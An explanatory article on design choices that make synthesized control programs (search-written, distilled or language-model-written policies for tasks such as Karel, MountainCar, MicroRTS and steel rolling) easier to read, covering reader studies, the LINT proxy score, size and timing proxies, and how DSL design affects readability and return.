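# Design choices that make synthesized control programs more readable, and what they cost

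## What is a synthesized control program, and what makes one hard to read?

A synthesized control program is code or a decision tree that an algorithm has written to control something, such as a robot, a racing car, a game character or a steel mill. The controller observes the state of its surroundings (e.g. a car's position and speed) and takes an action (e.g. pressing the accelerator). Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run from a starting state to an end), and a policy with a higher return does its task better.

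Much of the work on learned control uses a neural network as the policy, and a person who reads the network's weights learns almost nothing about what the controller will do. A person might be able to read a program instead. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, point out that earlier papers mostly presented particular programs and claimed that they were interpretable. They add that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose statements add layers and nodes, so being a program doesn't make a policy readable. Readability, the property that matters here, is how well and how fast a person can work out from the text what the program does. Simulatability is narrower. It is how easily a person can work out by hand the action a program takes in a given state.

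Decision trees count as control programs too. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes a tree policy as one in which each inner node compares a feature of the state with a cutoff value and each leaf names an action. The policy starts at the top, follows the test results down to a leaf and takes the action named there. A single-variable test looks at one quantity ("is the paddle's height below 40?"). A weighted-sum test compares a combination of several quantities with a cutoff, for instance the paddle's height minus the ball's, and trees built from such tests are called oblique trees. Any tree can be translated directly into nested if-else statements, but not every program can be translated into a tree, because a plain decision tree can't express loops.

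### Three routes to a program

The synthesizer, meaning whatever writes the program, can be a search algorithm, a learner or a language model.

Direct search begins with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar determines which programs the synthesizer can write. A toy grammar with the single form "if B then C", two conditions and two commands yields four programs. Real DSLs yield far too many to enumerate. The DSL for Karel, a grid-world robot used to teach programming, has five actions, five perceptions such as "the front is clear", and the usual loops and conditionals. The search runs a candidate program, measures its return, changes the program and keeps the changes that improve the return. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, search less directly. They first train a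 network to place random Karel programs in a space where nearby programs behave alike, then search that space for a program that earns a high return.

Distillation starts from a neural network that already does the task, and trains a small program or tree to imitate it. Copying the network's own runs is not enough, since an imperfect copy soon wanders into states that the network never visited. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in rounds. Their algorithm, VIPER, records what the network does, fits a tree to the records, lets the tree drive, and labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken there. It adds these to the pile, fits a new tree, and after the last round keeps the best one. It also weights each state *s* by

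$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where *V(s)* is the return the network can expect from *s* onwards and *Q(s,a)* is the return if it takes action *a* first. States where a blunder would be expensive therefore count for more.

A method can combine the two routes. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches a DSL for the program that behaves most like a trained network. It tries shorter templates first and then fits the constants in each.

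The third and newest route is to have a language model write the program. According to *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), this is attractive partly because a DSL takes a lot of work to design and older search methods struggle with the number of combinations. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of the state and a list of actions, and asks for a Python function that returns one action. The function plays an episode of, for example, the video game Pong. The model is then given a record of the play and the return, and rewrites the function. In one run, the first controllers moved the paddle to where the ball was. After a record showed the paddle arriving late, the model changed the target to where the ball would be five ticks later.

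People read controllers to check them before use, to correct them when they go wrong, and to take over a controller that someone or something else wrote. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for hot steel rolling. They want an expert to be able to inspect each decision, compare it with metallurgical principles and adjust thresholds before deployment. Automatic checks can miss faults, as they did with the best controller in the study. When rolling a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, it reaches 5.400015 mm and has 3.400015 mm left to remove, but the mill permits a reduction of at most 3.4 mm at that point. Instead of finishing, the controller requests a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator ignores passes under 1 mm, so the same request repeats until the episode ends. None of the eleven properties on the researchers' checklist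 required the controller to make progress. A casual reader might well have missed the 0.000015 mm excess too, but because the policy was code, the researchers could trace the stall to particular lines.

### Two short programs

The Karel task StairClimber puts the robot on a staircase in a 12 × 12 grid, with a marker somewhere on the stairs. Reaching the marker earns a reward of 1 and stepping off the stairs costs 1. A hill-climbing search found the following program, which Bashir and colleagues print with the DSL's bracket marks and which has five lines without them:

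```
while noMarkersPresent
    turnLeft
    move
    turnRight
    move
```

A reader who has never seen Karel can understand much of this program because it has no constants and its words mean roughly what they mean in English. Each pass through the loop moves the robot one cell to its left and one cell forward and leaves it facing the same way as before, so it travels along a diagonal until it finds a marker.

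The five-line program doesn't contain everything a reader needs to understand it. The word "stairs" doesn't appear in it, so the reader has to learn its purpose from the task description. The description must also supply the direction the robot faces at the start, which determines whether the diagonal leads up the stairs or into a wall. The loop travels in only one direction, so it would never reach a marker behind the robot, and nothing in the program rules out that case. The action also depends on more than the state, because the robot may turn or move in the same empty cell depending on which line the program has reached.

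The other program balances none of this on words. It drives the car in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print it as an example of a linear policy. Here it is with the terms of each sum reordered and their chain of comparisons shortened to the last two lines, which changes no action:

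```
y0 = 0.575 + 0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1]
y1 = -0.63 - 0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1]
y2 = 0.054 - 0.763*s[0] + 8.237*s[1]
scores = [y0, y1, y2]
action = scores.index(max(scores))
```

The program computes a score for each of the three actions and chooses the action with the highest score. A reader needs Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* documentation to learn what the symbols mean. `s[0]` is the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and `s[1]` is its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. Action 0 accelerates left, 1 does nothing and 2 accelerates right. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at position 0.5 or after 200 steps.

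With that information, a reader can simulate the program by hand fairly easily. For a car at rest at position −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car accelerates right. Finding the action in any state takes six multiplications and a few additions.

What the policy is *doing* takes algebra. Only differences between scores matter, and subtracting `y2` from `y0` shows that, at positions below about 0.41, the car accelerates left exactly when

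$$\text{velocity} < 0.044 \times \text{position} + 0.013.$$

Near the valley floor the right-hand side is close to zero, so the car pushes roughly in the direction it is already moving, as one does to get a swing going. High on the left slope it starts pushing right before it has stopped rolling left. The program does nothing only when the car is moving right at high speed. This sensible strategy fits in a few sentences, but hardly any of it is visible in the nine constants. The number 0.969 has no meaning on its own, because adding the same expression to all three scores can change every constant without changing any action. Trivedi and colleagues call it program aliasing when different program texts produce identical behaviour. Because of aliasing, one can look for a more readable text with the same behaviour.

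### Where the difficulty comes from

Even a short program can mislead a reader who doesn't know its primitives. MicroRTS is a small strategy game in which one program commands all of a player's units. To explain the game's DSL, Bashir and colleagues use an example program that loops over the units and issues four commands: train a Ranged unit, harvest (with the number 9), attack the closest enemy, and train a Worker. The interpreter skips any command that a unit can't carry out, and once a unit has an action, later commands can't change it. So a Base acts only on the last command, while nine Workers harvest and the rest attack. The program doesn't state these rules, and a newcomer would assume that every unit carries out all four commands in order. The designer has to address this problem when choosing the language, before the search begins.

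A program can also be clear line by line but too long or deeply nested to take in. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of VIPER, whose trees can have hundreds of nodes. Finding the action for one state means following a single path down the tree, which is harder when the tree is deep, while understanding the whole policy means reading every branch. The search usually keeps programs small by lowering a candidate's score for each extra line or level, or by imposing a hard cap on size. In the 2024 method, the user sets a maximum number of leaves, *K*, which limits the tree to 2*K* − 1 nodes.

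A fitting procedure chose the constants in the MountainCar program, and no reader can say why one is 22.592 rather than 22. Such constants can make a program hard to understand even when the code around them is readable. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write 14 commented terms, such as forward velocity and body pitch, but a numerical search then fitted a weight for each term and each of six motors, and those 84 weights determine the robot's behaviour. The obvious remedy is to round the constants, normally after the search, but whether a controller such as the MountainCar policy would still work needs to be tested.

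A program is also harder to read when it doesn't name the parts of a long expression. The car-racing program of Verma and colleagues decides how hard to accelerate by testing whether 0.001 minus the track position and 0.001 plus the track position are both positive, which is true only when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. The program then writes out a long three-part formula twice, changing only one number, from 0.44 to 0.40. The whole expression means "aim for an engine speed of 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere", but that is hard to see without two or three intermediate variables, which name the values of parts of a larger expression. Language models tend to add these variables without being asked, such as `predicted_ball_y` and `deadzone` in the Pong controller. The names aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and a comment in the same controller refers to ten ticks where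 the code uses five.

Dead code is code that can be removed without changing the program's behaviour in any state. It wastes the reader's time and can mislead them. The best steel-rolling controller contains a branch with the comment "CONSERVATIVE", which appears to split the last reduction into two careful passes. The branch never runs, because an earlier line handles every case that would reach it, so an engineer who trusted the comment would believe in a precaution that doesn't exist. The Flappy Bird controller that Ahmed and colleagues print contains three tests of the bird's speed that have no effect, because the bird does nothing whether they pass or fail. Simplification after synthesis removes dead code, and can also prune branches that do have some effect.

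| Source of difficulty | Design choice | When it usually acts | Where else it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar primitives | Language of the program | Before the search | – |
| Length and nesting | Penalties on length and depth | During the search | – |
| Arbitrary constants | Rounding | After the search | Before, if the grammar has only round numbers |
| Unnamed sub-expressions | Named intermediate variables | After the search | During, if a language model names things as it writes |
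| Code that does nothing | Simplification | After the search | During, if the synthesizer tidies each candidate |

The MicroRTS grammar contains only sixteen numbers, all of them whole, so its constants are in effect rounded in advance. The oblique trees of 2024 similarly restrict weights to 1 or −1.

Some of these choices can lower the return. A narrower language may exclude the best policy, a penalty may steer the search away from it, and rounding or pruning may change the action in some states. Naming a sub-expression in a finished program or deleting dead code changes no action, so it does not affect the return.

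## How can one tell that a change made a program easier to read?

A good way to tell is to give the program to people who have never seen it and measure what they understand. Someone who rounds the constants in the MountainCar program, or names parts of it, will probably find the new version easier to read, but that impression isn't worth much because they already know what the program does. Researchers who synthesize controllers rarely test readability on new readers, and most claims about it rest on weaker evidence.

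### Four grades of evidence

The strongest evidence is a controlled experiment in which readers answer questions about versions of one program that differ in a single respect, and the experimenter measures how many they answer correctly and how long they take. Feitelson's *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* reviews such experiments on ordinary code. In one, Ajami and colleagues wrote snippets that did the same thing with different constructs, and found a difference in understanding between loops that count up and loops that count down.

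It is hard to change only one thing in a program. Named intermediate variables, for example, usually add lines, so if readers do worse with them, the extra lines might be the reason. Feitelson sees no good solution, because padding the shorter version would spoil it in other ways. But if readers do better with the longer version despite its length, the result is more convincing.

Comparing different programs gives weaker evidence. The researcher looks for features that go with good answers from readers, but the programs differ in many ways at once. If readers give better answers about a short program for an easy task than about a long program for a hard one, the researcher can't tell whether the length or the task made the difference.

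Proxy measures, such as line count, leaf count and running time, need no human readers, so researchers can apply them to thousands of programs. But they are only useful if people find programs with low values easier to read. Line count can be badly misleading. Bashir and colleagues compared three plain C programs of 18, 11 and 16 lines with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code, which solve the same problems in 9, 6 and 4 lines. Line count would wrongly rank the contest entries as more readable.

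The weakest grade is the authors' own assertion that a program is readable, usually with a specimen. This is still common in 2026. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, describe their policies as human-readable and print one for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It pushes the cart left when

$$-0.16 - 0.31f_0 - 2.1f_1 - 6.6f_2 - 2.3f_3 > 0$$

and right otherwise, where the four symbols stand for the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. They leave it to future work to check whether people can interpret such programs more easily. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) contains a similar condition for choosing a scheduling rule, with weights on five quantities. The explanation that follows it mentions only two of the five, and it too leaves studies with people for later.

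### Two studies with readers

Bashir and colleagues tested synthesized control programs on readers in two studies. They recruited through the mailing lists of two computing departments in different countries. Sixty people from one department read MicroRTS programs, and 33 from the other read Karel programs. Their average age was about 23. On a scale of programming experience from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS group averaged 1.78 and the Karel group 2.68. The less experienced group read the stranger language, so we can't tell from a difference in scores between the studies which language is easier to read.

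All participants first read a tutorial on the game and its language and answered review questions. The MicroRTS group also saw an example program with an explanation of its behaviour. For each program, participants then rated how interpretable it was, from 1 to 5, watched several videos, each showing a match or a robot at work, and picked the one that best fit the program.

The Karel group read five programs, each written for a different task, so that study compares different programs. The MicroRTS group read two programs and a version of each that the researchers had padded with dead code. This comes close to a controlled comparison, although the padded versions are also longer and contain more conditions. Each participant saw both versions, and although the researchers shuffled the order, some participants must have read a padded program after working out the plain one.

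Participants' ratings of a program do not always match how often they pick the right video for it. They gave the program for Seeder, a task in which the robot puts a marker in every cell, an average rating of 2.5, the lowest of the five, and the Maze program 4.0. Yet about the same share picked the right video for each, 66% for Seeder and 69% for Maze. They rated the program for TopOff, in which the robot adds a marker on top of each existing one, higher than Seeder's, at 3.1, but only 31% picked the right video.

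A readability rating records what people *think* they understand. They can be confident and wrong, or understand a program and still dislike it. Feitelson objects to experiments that use such opinions as a measurement, partly because each person decides for themselves what counts as understanding. Habit can also affect ratings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a test of policy summaries on 20 people, who answered questions better with a new kind of summary but showed little preference for it. The older kind looked like a flowchart, and its familiarity may have made up for its being less clear.

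Video answers have the opposite weakness, since a person can pick the right video without understanding the program. Some participants told the researchers that they could easily rule out certain options for Seeder, which would have raised its score. Plausible wrong answers are also hard to write for questions about ordinary code. Feitelson mentions a study that asked people to recall a variable's name and offered `fill_pathname`, `full_mathname`, `full_pathname` and `full_pathnum`. Only `full_pathname` makes sense as a variable name, so people could have answered correctly without reading the code.

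A third kind of question asks for the action in a given state. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had 50 people trace a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man in four states. The tree tests quantities that a neural network computed from the screen, and they have no meaning that a person could name. A question might state that feature 12 is 15111.683. Someone can follow the tests to the correct leaf without any idea why Ms. Pac-Man should go that way, so the exercise measures simulatability and gives little evidence about readability in the wider sense. Feitelson draws much the same distinction for ordinary code, between tracing a function that tries to divide a number by every smaller number and understanding that it checks for primes. Because Qian and colleagues used only one tree, their study also can't show whether a smaller tree or rounder thresholds would have helped.

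### The LINT score

Because reader studies take time and money, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a proxy that uses language models in place of people. They assume that if a program is readable, one can describe its behaviour in ordinary words well enough for somebody else to rebuild it. Their LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability") tests this in four steps:

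1. A language model, the explainer, receives the program and a description of its DSL. It writes an account of how the program behaves, and its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line directions.
2. Another model checks that the account follows these rules. If it doesn't, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A model called the reconstructor receives the account and the description of the DSL, but not the program. It writes a program that should behave as described.
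4. The researchers run both programs and compare what they do.

One way to compare them is to count how often they choose the same action. If π is the original program, π′ the rebuilt one and *S* a set of states that the original passes through, the agreement is

$$B(\pi,\pi') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[\pi(s)=\pi'(s)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. A value of 1 means that the programs agreed in every state. Models don't write the same thing each time, so the researchers repeat the procedure five times. The 2023 version kept the best of the five results, and the later version averages them.

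In the Maze program, for example, the robot turns right if the way there is clear, and otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear. It then moves one cell and repeats these steps until it finds a marker. In one trial, the explainer described this in a few plain sentences, and the reconstructor wrote a program that looked different because it checked the right side again after every left turn. The extra check makes no difference, because after a left turn the robot's right side faces the wall that was just in front of it. This trial scored a perfect 1.0, but others went wrong, and Maze's average score was 0.63.

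The rules on jargon and line-by-line directions are meant to stop the explainer from passing on the program itself. Without them, the explainer could dictate all the weights of a neural network, and the network would count as perfectly readable. Bashir and colleagues therefore advise against using LINT as a target for the synthesizer, since optimization might get around the rules.

The 2023 paper tested LINT only on programs that the researchers assumed were easier or harder to read. The two later reader studies made it possible to compare the score with people's ratings and video answers. For comparison, Bashir and colleagues also asked the model to score each program's interpretability directly, from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

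| Score | Study | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with video answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINT | Karel | 0.447 | 0.204 |
| LINT | MicroRTS | 0.278 | 0.126 |
| Direct score | Karel | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Direct score | MicroRTS | −0.16 | −0.07 |

LINT did much better than the direct score, but it correlates only weakly with measured understanding. A correlation of 0.204 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether people picked the right video. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between people. There were also only five Karel programs. StairClimber and Maze had LINT scores of 0.93 and 0.63, while the other three scored less than 0.05. The scores separated the easy programs from the hard ones but could not be used to rank the hard ones, so LINT is too coarse to show whether one small edit helped.

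LINT is particularly unsuited to judging constants. The instructions for MicroRTS required the explainer to include the program's numbers in its account. If the same instructions applied to the MountainCar program, the reconstructor could copy 22.592 exactly from the account, so rounding it to 23 would not improve the score.

All these results come from GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so they are best treated as historical. The closest later tests used other kinds of text. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), which tested prose, three versions of the direct question to a language model ranked among the best of many metrics at matching people's judgements. The direct score may have failed on control programs because GPT-4 was too weak or the DSLs too unfamiliar, and a current model might do better. Bashir and colleagues published their programs and prompts, so repeating the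 test would be fairly easy.

A repeat would also need carefully chosen readers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers. Similarly, a score that matches the ratings of computing students may not match those of an engineer in a steel mill. People within a group can also disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines model scores for 124 code snippets with nine human raters. It sorts the snippets by how much the raters agreed with each other before comparing their ratings with the model's scores.

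### Running time and size

Assessing about 40,000 policies with a language model would be slow, so Kohler and colleagues use two proxies. They measure inference time, the seconds a computer takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single action. They measure program size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

These measurements are misleading unless all the policies are written in the same form. A program can hide its policy behind a line such as `action = policy.predict(s)`, which looks the same whether the policy has nine constants or nine thousand. The software library that runs this line may also do many multiplications at once, which a person can't do. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite each policy as plain Python that performs one operation after another, a step they call unfolding. The MountainCar program with its nine visible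 constants was produced this way. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same values regardless of how many parameters they had. That contradicts earlier user studies, in which people found trees of some sizes easier to interpret than others.

Once the policies are written out, the two proxies, time and size, can rank them in opposite orders. Take a balanced decision tree with 64 leaves and a small neural network with two layers of four units, both for CartPole. To find one action, a reader makes six comparisons in the tree or does 40 multiplications in the network. But the tree has 63 tests and takes up about 190 lines of nested if-else statements, while the network needs about a dozen lines. On simple control problems, Kohler and colleagues also found that trees took less time than networks, but that a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

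People may not understand the dozen lines any better, since most readers would get nothing from them except a way to compute the action. Kohler and colleagues didn't test any readers themselves. They defend their proxies by showing that the proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but several of those studies concerned classifiers, not controllers.

The proxies also work better for some design choices than for others. Deleting dead code reduces the size, which seems right. Changing 22.592 to 23 saves four characters and hardly any time, whether or not it helps the reader. Replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` makes the program longer, so it scores worse even though the change may well help people. Programs with loops are also hard to measure, because their written-out length depends on how often the loop runs, which for StairClimber would depend on how far away the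 marker is.

### Measuring what a change costs

To find out what a change costs, one compares the return before and after it. Returns vary from episode to episode, usually because the starting state varies, and a difference between two averages may be luck. If the return of a single episode has standard deviation σ, and each version plays *n* episodes independently, the standard error of the difference is

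$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With σ = 20, that is about 9 points for ten episodes and about 3 for a hundred. A loss of 10 points could easily be due to chance with ten episodes, but is unlikely to be with a hundred. Starting both versions from the same states usually reduces the noise further, because a difficult start then affects both.

Kohler and colleagues ran each selected policy for 100 new episodes. The episodes have to be new because when a policy is selected for its high score, luck has probably raised that score slightly.

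When a change applies to a finished program, as rounding and pruning do, running more episodes is enough to measure its effect. A new language or a length penalty changes what the synthesizer writes, and the synthesizer may write a good program in one run and a poor one in the next, so one needs several runs with and without the change. Hu and colleagues used three runs to test an earlier method that trains a weighted mixture of programs and then keeps only the most likely one. In MountainCar, the average return fell from −172.5 to −178.6, but the standard deviation between runs was 30 or more, so the drop could be due to chance. When the task was to steer a four-legged robot through a maze, the return fell from 363 to −506, with standard deviations of 180 and 105, so three runs were enough to show a serious loss.

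Some researchers report how often the new policy chooses the same action as the old one. Agreement can't replace the return as a measure, because a few wrong actions at critical moments can do more damage than many harmless ones. In a spacecraft-landing task tested by Qian and colleagues, a decision tree agreed with the original network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A policy made of weighted sums agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

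The return should also be measured on the program that people read. Qian and colleagues based their reader questions on a tree they had cut to three levels to make it legible, but they measured the return of the full tree, so the short tree's performance on Ms. Pac-Man is unknown.

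## How much depends on the language the programs are written in?

Before the search starts, the designer chooses the language, which determines what a program can observe and do, whether it can use loops and memory, and what form its tests take. A bad choice is hard to make up for later. If the language has no test for whether the way ahead is clear, the synthesizer can't use one, and rounding or pruning the finished program won't add it. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) expresses the usual hope that designers can choose a language whose programs are easier to understand and verify. But the same choice limits the return any program can achieve.

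### How a grammar works

A grammar is a list of replacement rules. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, print the one for Karel. Without the bracket marks and the if-else form, it looks like this:

```
statement  → action
           | statement ; statement
           | if condition: statement
           | while condition: statement
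           | repeat number: statement
condition  → perception | not perception
perception → frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
           | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
action     → move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
```

The vertical bar means "or". To write a program, one starts from the word `statement` and keeps replacing any word that has a rule until no such word is left:

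```
statement
while condition: statement
while perception: statement
while frontIsClear: statement
while frontIsClear: statement ; statement
while frontIsClear: action ; action
while frontIsClear: putMarker ; move
```

The resulting program lays a trail of markers up to the wall. A synthesizer can work this way too. Krishnan and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the next replacement, using the finished program's return as its reward.

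Even this small grammar, with ten conditions and five actions, allows 10 × 5⁴ = 6,250 programs that consist of one `while` loop around four actions, including the StairClimber program. Each additional action multiplies the number by five. Some of these programs are duplicates, because `not noMarkersPresent` means the same as `markersPresent`.

Other programs are impossible to write in Karel. It has no variables, so a program can't keep a running count of the markers the robot has passed. It has no coordinates, so a program can't check whether the robot is in the top half of the grid. It also has no "and", so a program that tests two conditions must put one `if` inside another.

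A low return doesn't prove that the language is at fault. In the task FourCorners, the robot starts in the bottom row of an empty grid and has to put a marker in each corner. Krishnan and colleagues report an average return of 0.35, on a scale that goes up to 1.1, both for their own method and for that of Trivedi and colleagues. Their method tried 55 programs and the older one 9,872. Yet the language contains this program:

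```
repeat 4:
    while frontIsClear: move
    putMarker
    turnLeft
```

If the robot starts facing right, it walks to the end of each wall in turn and marks all four corners. A good program could be written in the language, but neither search found it.

### Sensor readings or words from the domain

A language's primitives are the quantities, tests and actions that its grammar doesn't break down any further. A designer can keep them close to the raw sensor readings or choose terms that people in the field already use.

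Verma and colleagues used a language that works directly with sensor readings. Their programs for the car-racing game TORCS receive the recent readings of 29 sensors. The expression `peek(h, -1)` gives a sensor's latest reading, and `peek(h, -2)` gives the one before. The word `fold` combines several readings, and in these programs it adds up the latest five. Few people outside functional programming would know these words.

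A control engineer would still recognize the pattern they make, which is a PID controller. It sets the accelerator from three quantities: the gap between the engine speed and its target (*P*), the sum of recent gaps (*I*), and how fast the gap is changing (*D*). One of the acceleration programs computes

$$3.97\,P + 0.01\,I + 48.79\,D.$$

Verma and colleagues used the letters P, I and D in their grammar, but the printed programs contain only peek and fold operations. If the grammar had treated a PID controller as a single primitive, an engineer would have needed to read only one familiar word and a few settings.

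Karel's `frontIsClear` and the vocabulary that Krishnan and colleagues use for chess are at the other extreme. They write the fork, a standard chess tactic, as a rule with four parts: make the move, the moved piece attacks one square, it attacks another square, and the two squares are different. A chess player can follow this easily. But "attacks" stands for a different pattern of squares for each kind of piece, so someone has to program its definition correctly, and the reader has to know that definition or trust it.

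Familiar words can also give readers false confidence. The MicroRTS commands (`build`, `train`, `harvest`, `attack`) look easy, but the two unstated rules from the earlier example (units skip commands they can't carry out, and a unit's first order is final) have surprising effects when loops are nested, as in this program from Bashir and colleagues:

```
for each unit u:
    u.build(Barracks, Up, 1)
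    for each unit u:
        u.attack(Closest)
```

Only the first Worker can build a Barracks, though most programmers would expect every Worker to try. The inner loop runs in full during the first pass of the outer loop, and it orders every unit that can attack and is still without an order to attack. By the time the outer loop reaches the second Worker, that Worker is already attacking, so the build command has no effect on it. In general, commands in an inner loop take priority over commands outside it. The program doesn't show this rule or the order in which the loop visits the units (Workers, then Barracks and Bases, then soldiers), which also matters.

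A reader may even need to know the game's prices to see that two programs behave the same way. When Bashir and colleagues had a language model rebuild a ten-line MicroRTS program from a description, the new version put the command to train Workers in the outer loop instead of the inner one. The two versions play alike, even though under the priority rule other purchases could now use up the resources first. At the start of the game, the player has no Barracks in which to train soldiers and doesn't yet have the resources to build one, so nothing competes with the Workers.

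Participants rated the two MicroRTS programs without padding 3.9 out of 5 on average, but only 56% and 59% picked the right video. Unstated rules could explain their overconfidence, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

*Scheduling That Speaks* presents a recent language based on its users' vocabulary. The task is to schedule a factory in which each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A program's inputs are five summary quantities, such as the share of machines that are available, rather than details of individual operations. The program can only choose among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "first in, first out" and "shortest processing time", and the chosen rule determines the operation. The only control flow is if-else.

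A production planner would immediately understand the actions in such a program, but would struggle to say when the factory will take each one, because every test is a weighted sum of all five quantities. The one program printed in the paper has two tests and twelve constants, and it chooses among three rules: "most work remaining", "least operations remaining" and "shortest processing time".

Sometimes a program is easy to read because the difficult part is inside its primitives. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, synthesized a program that steers a four-legged robot through a maze with the actions UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. Each action is a neural network, trained beforehand to walk in that direction. Reading the program may help someone check the robot's route, but not work out why the robot fell over.

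High-level primitives can make programs easier to find as well as easier to read. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* gives the example of a ready-made test for whether the agent is close to an object. A program could use this test in several places, and the synthesizer might need fewer trials because it wouldn't have to build the test from coordinates.

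### Loops and memory

A loop lets a short program do a long job. It can also give the program a memory, as in StairClimber, where the next action depends on which line the program has reached. Some tasks need this. In TopOff, the robot has to walk along a row and add one marker wherever it finds one. This program does so, except in the last cell:

```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent: putMarker
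    move
```

Now suppose the language had the same perceptions but only if-else, and the program chose an action afresh at every step. When the robot reaches a marker and adds another, its perceptions don't change, so it keeps adding markers. No if-else program, however long, can get past the first marker it adds to.

In many control tasks, this restriction does no harm because the observations already include what the program would otherwise need memory to work out. MountainCar, for example, supplies the car's velocity as well as its position. If it supplied only the position, a program would have to compare two successive readings, as Verma and colleagues' programs do to find out how fast the engine speed is changing.

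DiPRL, a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues, uses a language without loops. A program is either an action or "if test then action else program". Since only the `else` part can contain another test, every program is a chain read from top to bottom, and an action applies when its test succeeds and all the tests above it have failed. In the scheduling language, both the `then` and `else` parts can branch, so a program can be a tree. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that when the best strategy needs loops or a way to represent time, their method may produce a readable program that performs worse. They want to add such constructs later.

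Adding loops would probably make their programs harder to simulate by hand. When a program has no loops or memory, a reader can work out the action from the current state alone, but otherwise the reader also has to know how the program got to where it is. Still, most readers in Bashir and colleagues' study picked the right video for the Maze program, which has one loop inside another.

Even the word `if` can mislead. Qiu and Zhu train their programs by making many small adjustments to the constants, which works only if a small adjustment has a small effect. An ordinary `if` jumps from one branch to the other, so theirs blends the two:

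$$\text{action} = \sigma(z)\cdot\text{first branch} + (1-\sigma(z))\cdot\text{second branch}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here *z* is the weighted sum in the condition, and σ(*z*) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *z* grows.

The difference matters in the maze program, which has three branches. Suppose the goal is at (6, −6) and the robot is at (3, 0). The sum in the first condition is then −0.475. The first branch, which is almost entirely UP, still gets 38% of the weight, although anyone who read the `if` in the normal way would skip it. Nearly all the rest goes to the third branch, which is mostly RIGHT, so the resulting action is about 36% UP and 54% RIGHT, and the robot moves diagonally. Qiu and Zhu describe a curved path up and to the right for this goal, but they explain it with coloured maps that show how strong each branch is at each point in the maze. DiPRL ends up with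 ordinary yes-or-no tests, so its finished programs don't have this problem.

### Tests of one quantity or several

Each condition in the maze program is a weighted sum of six quantities: the robot's two coordinates, the goal's two coordinates, an angle and a distance. Qiu and Zhu call their policies highly interpretable, but Bashir and colleagues think people with general programming experience would probably find chains of such conditions unreadable. They didn't include any such chains in their study.

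Bashir and colleagues support this view with a comparison to neural networks. In a common type called a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once one knows which units are positive, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum. One can therefore rewrite the network as a tree that tests whether each unit is positive. A network with two units gives at most four cases, each with its own formula. They argue that, since trees of weighted-sum tests and ReLU networks can express the same policies, anyone who considers the trees readable would have to say the same of the networks.

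The argument is weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for size. A network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so one with 20 units might need a tree with about a million leaves. That nobody can read a tree that large doesn't show that nobody can read one with three leaves. Bashir and colleagues themselves accept that experts might be able to read small, sparse trees, in which most of the weights are zero.

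A sparse sum can even be easier to read. In Pong, "is the ball higher than the paddle?" is a weighted-sum test with weights of 1 and −1. A tree of single-variable tests can only approximate it. On a screen 200 pixels high, for example, the tree could sort the ball's height into 20 bands of 10 pixels and then compare the paddle's height with a different cutoff in each band. That takes 39 tests instead of one, and a reader would have to look at many of them to see that together they approximate a comparison of two heights.

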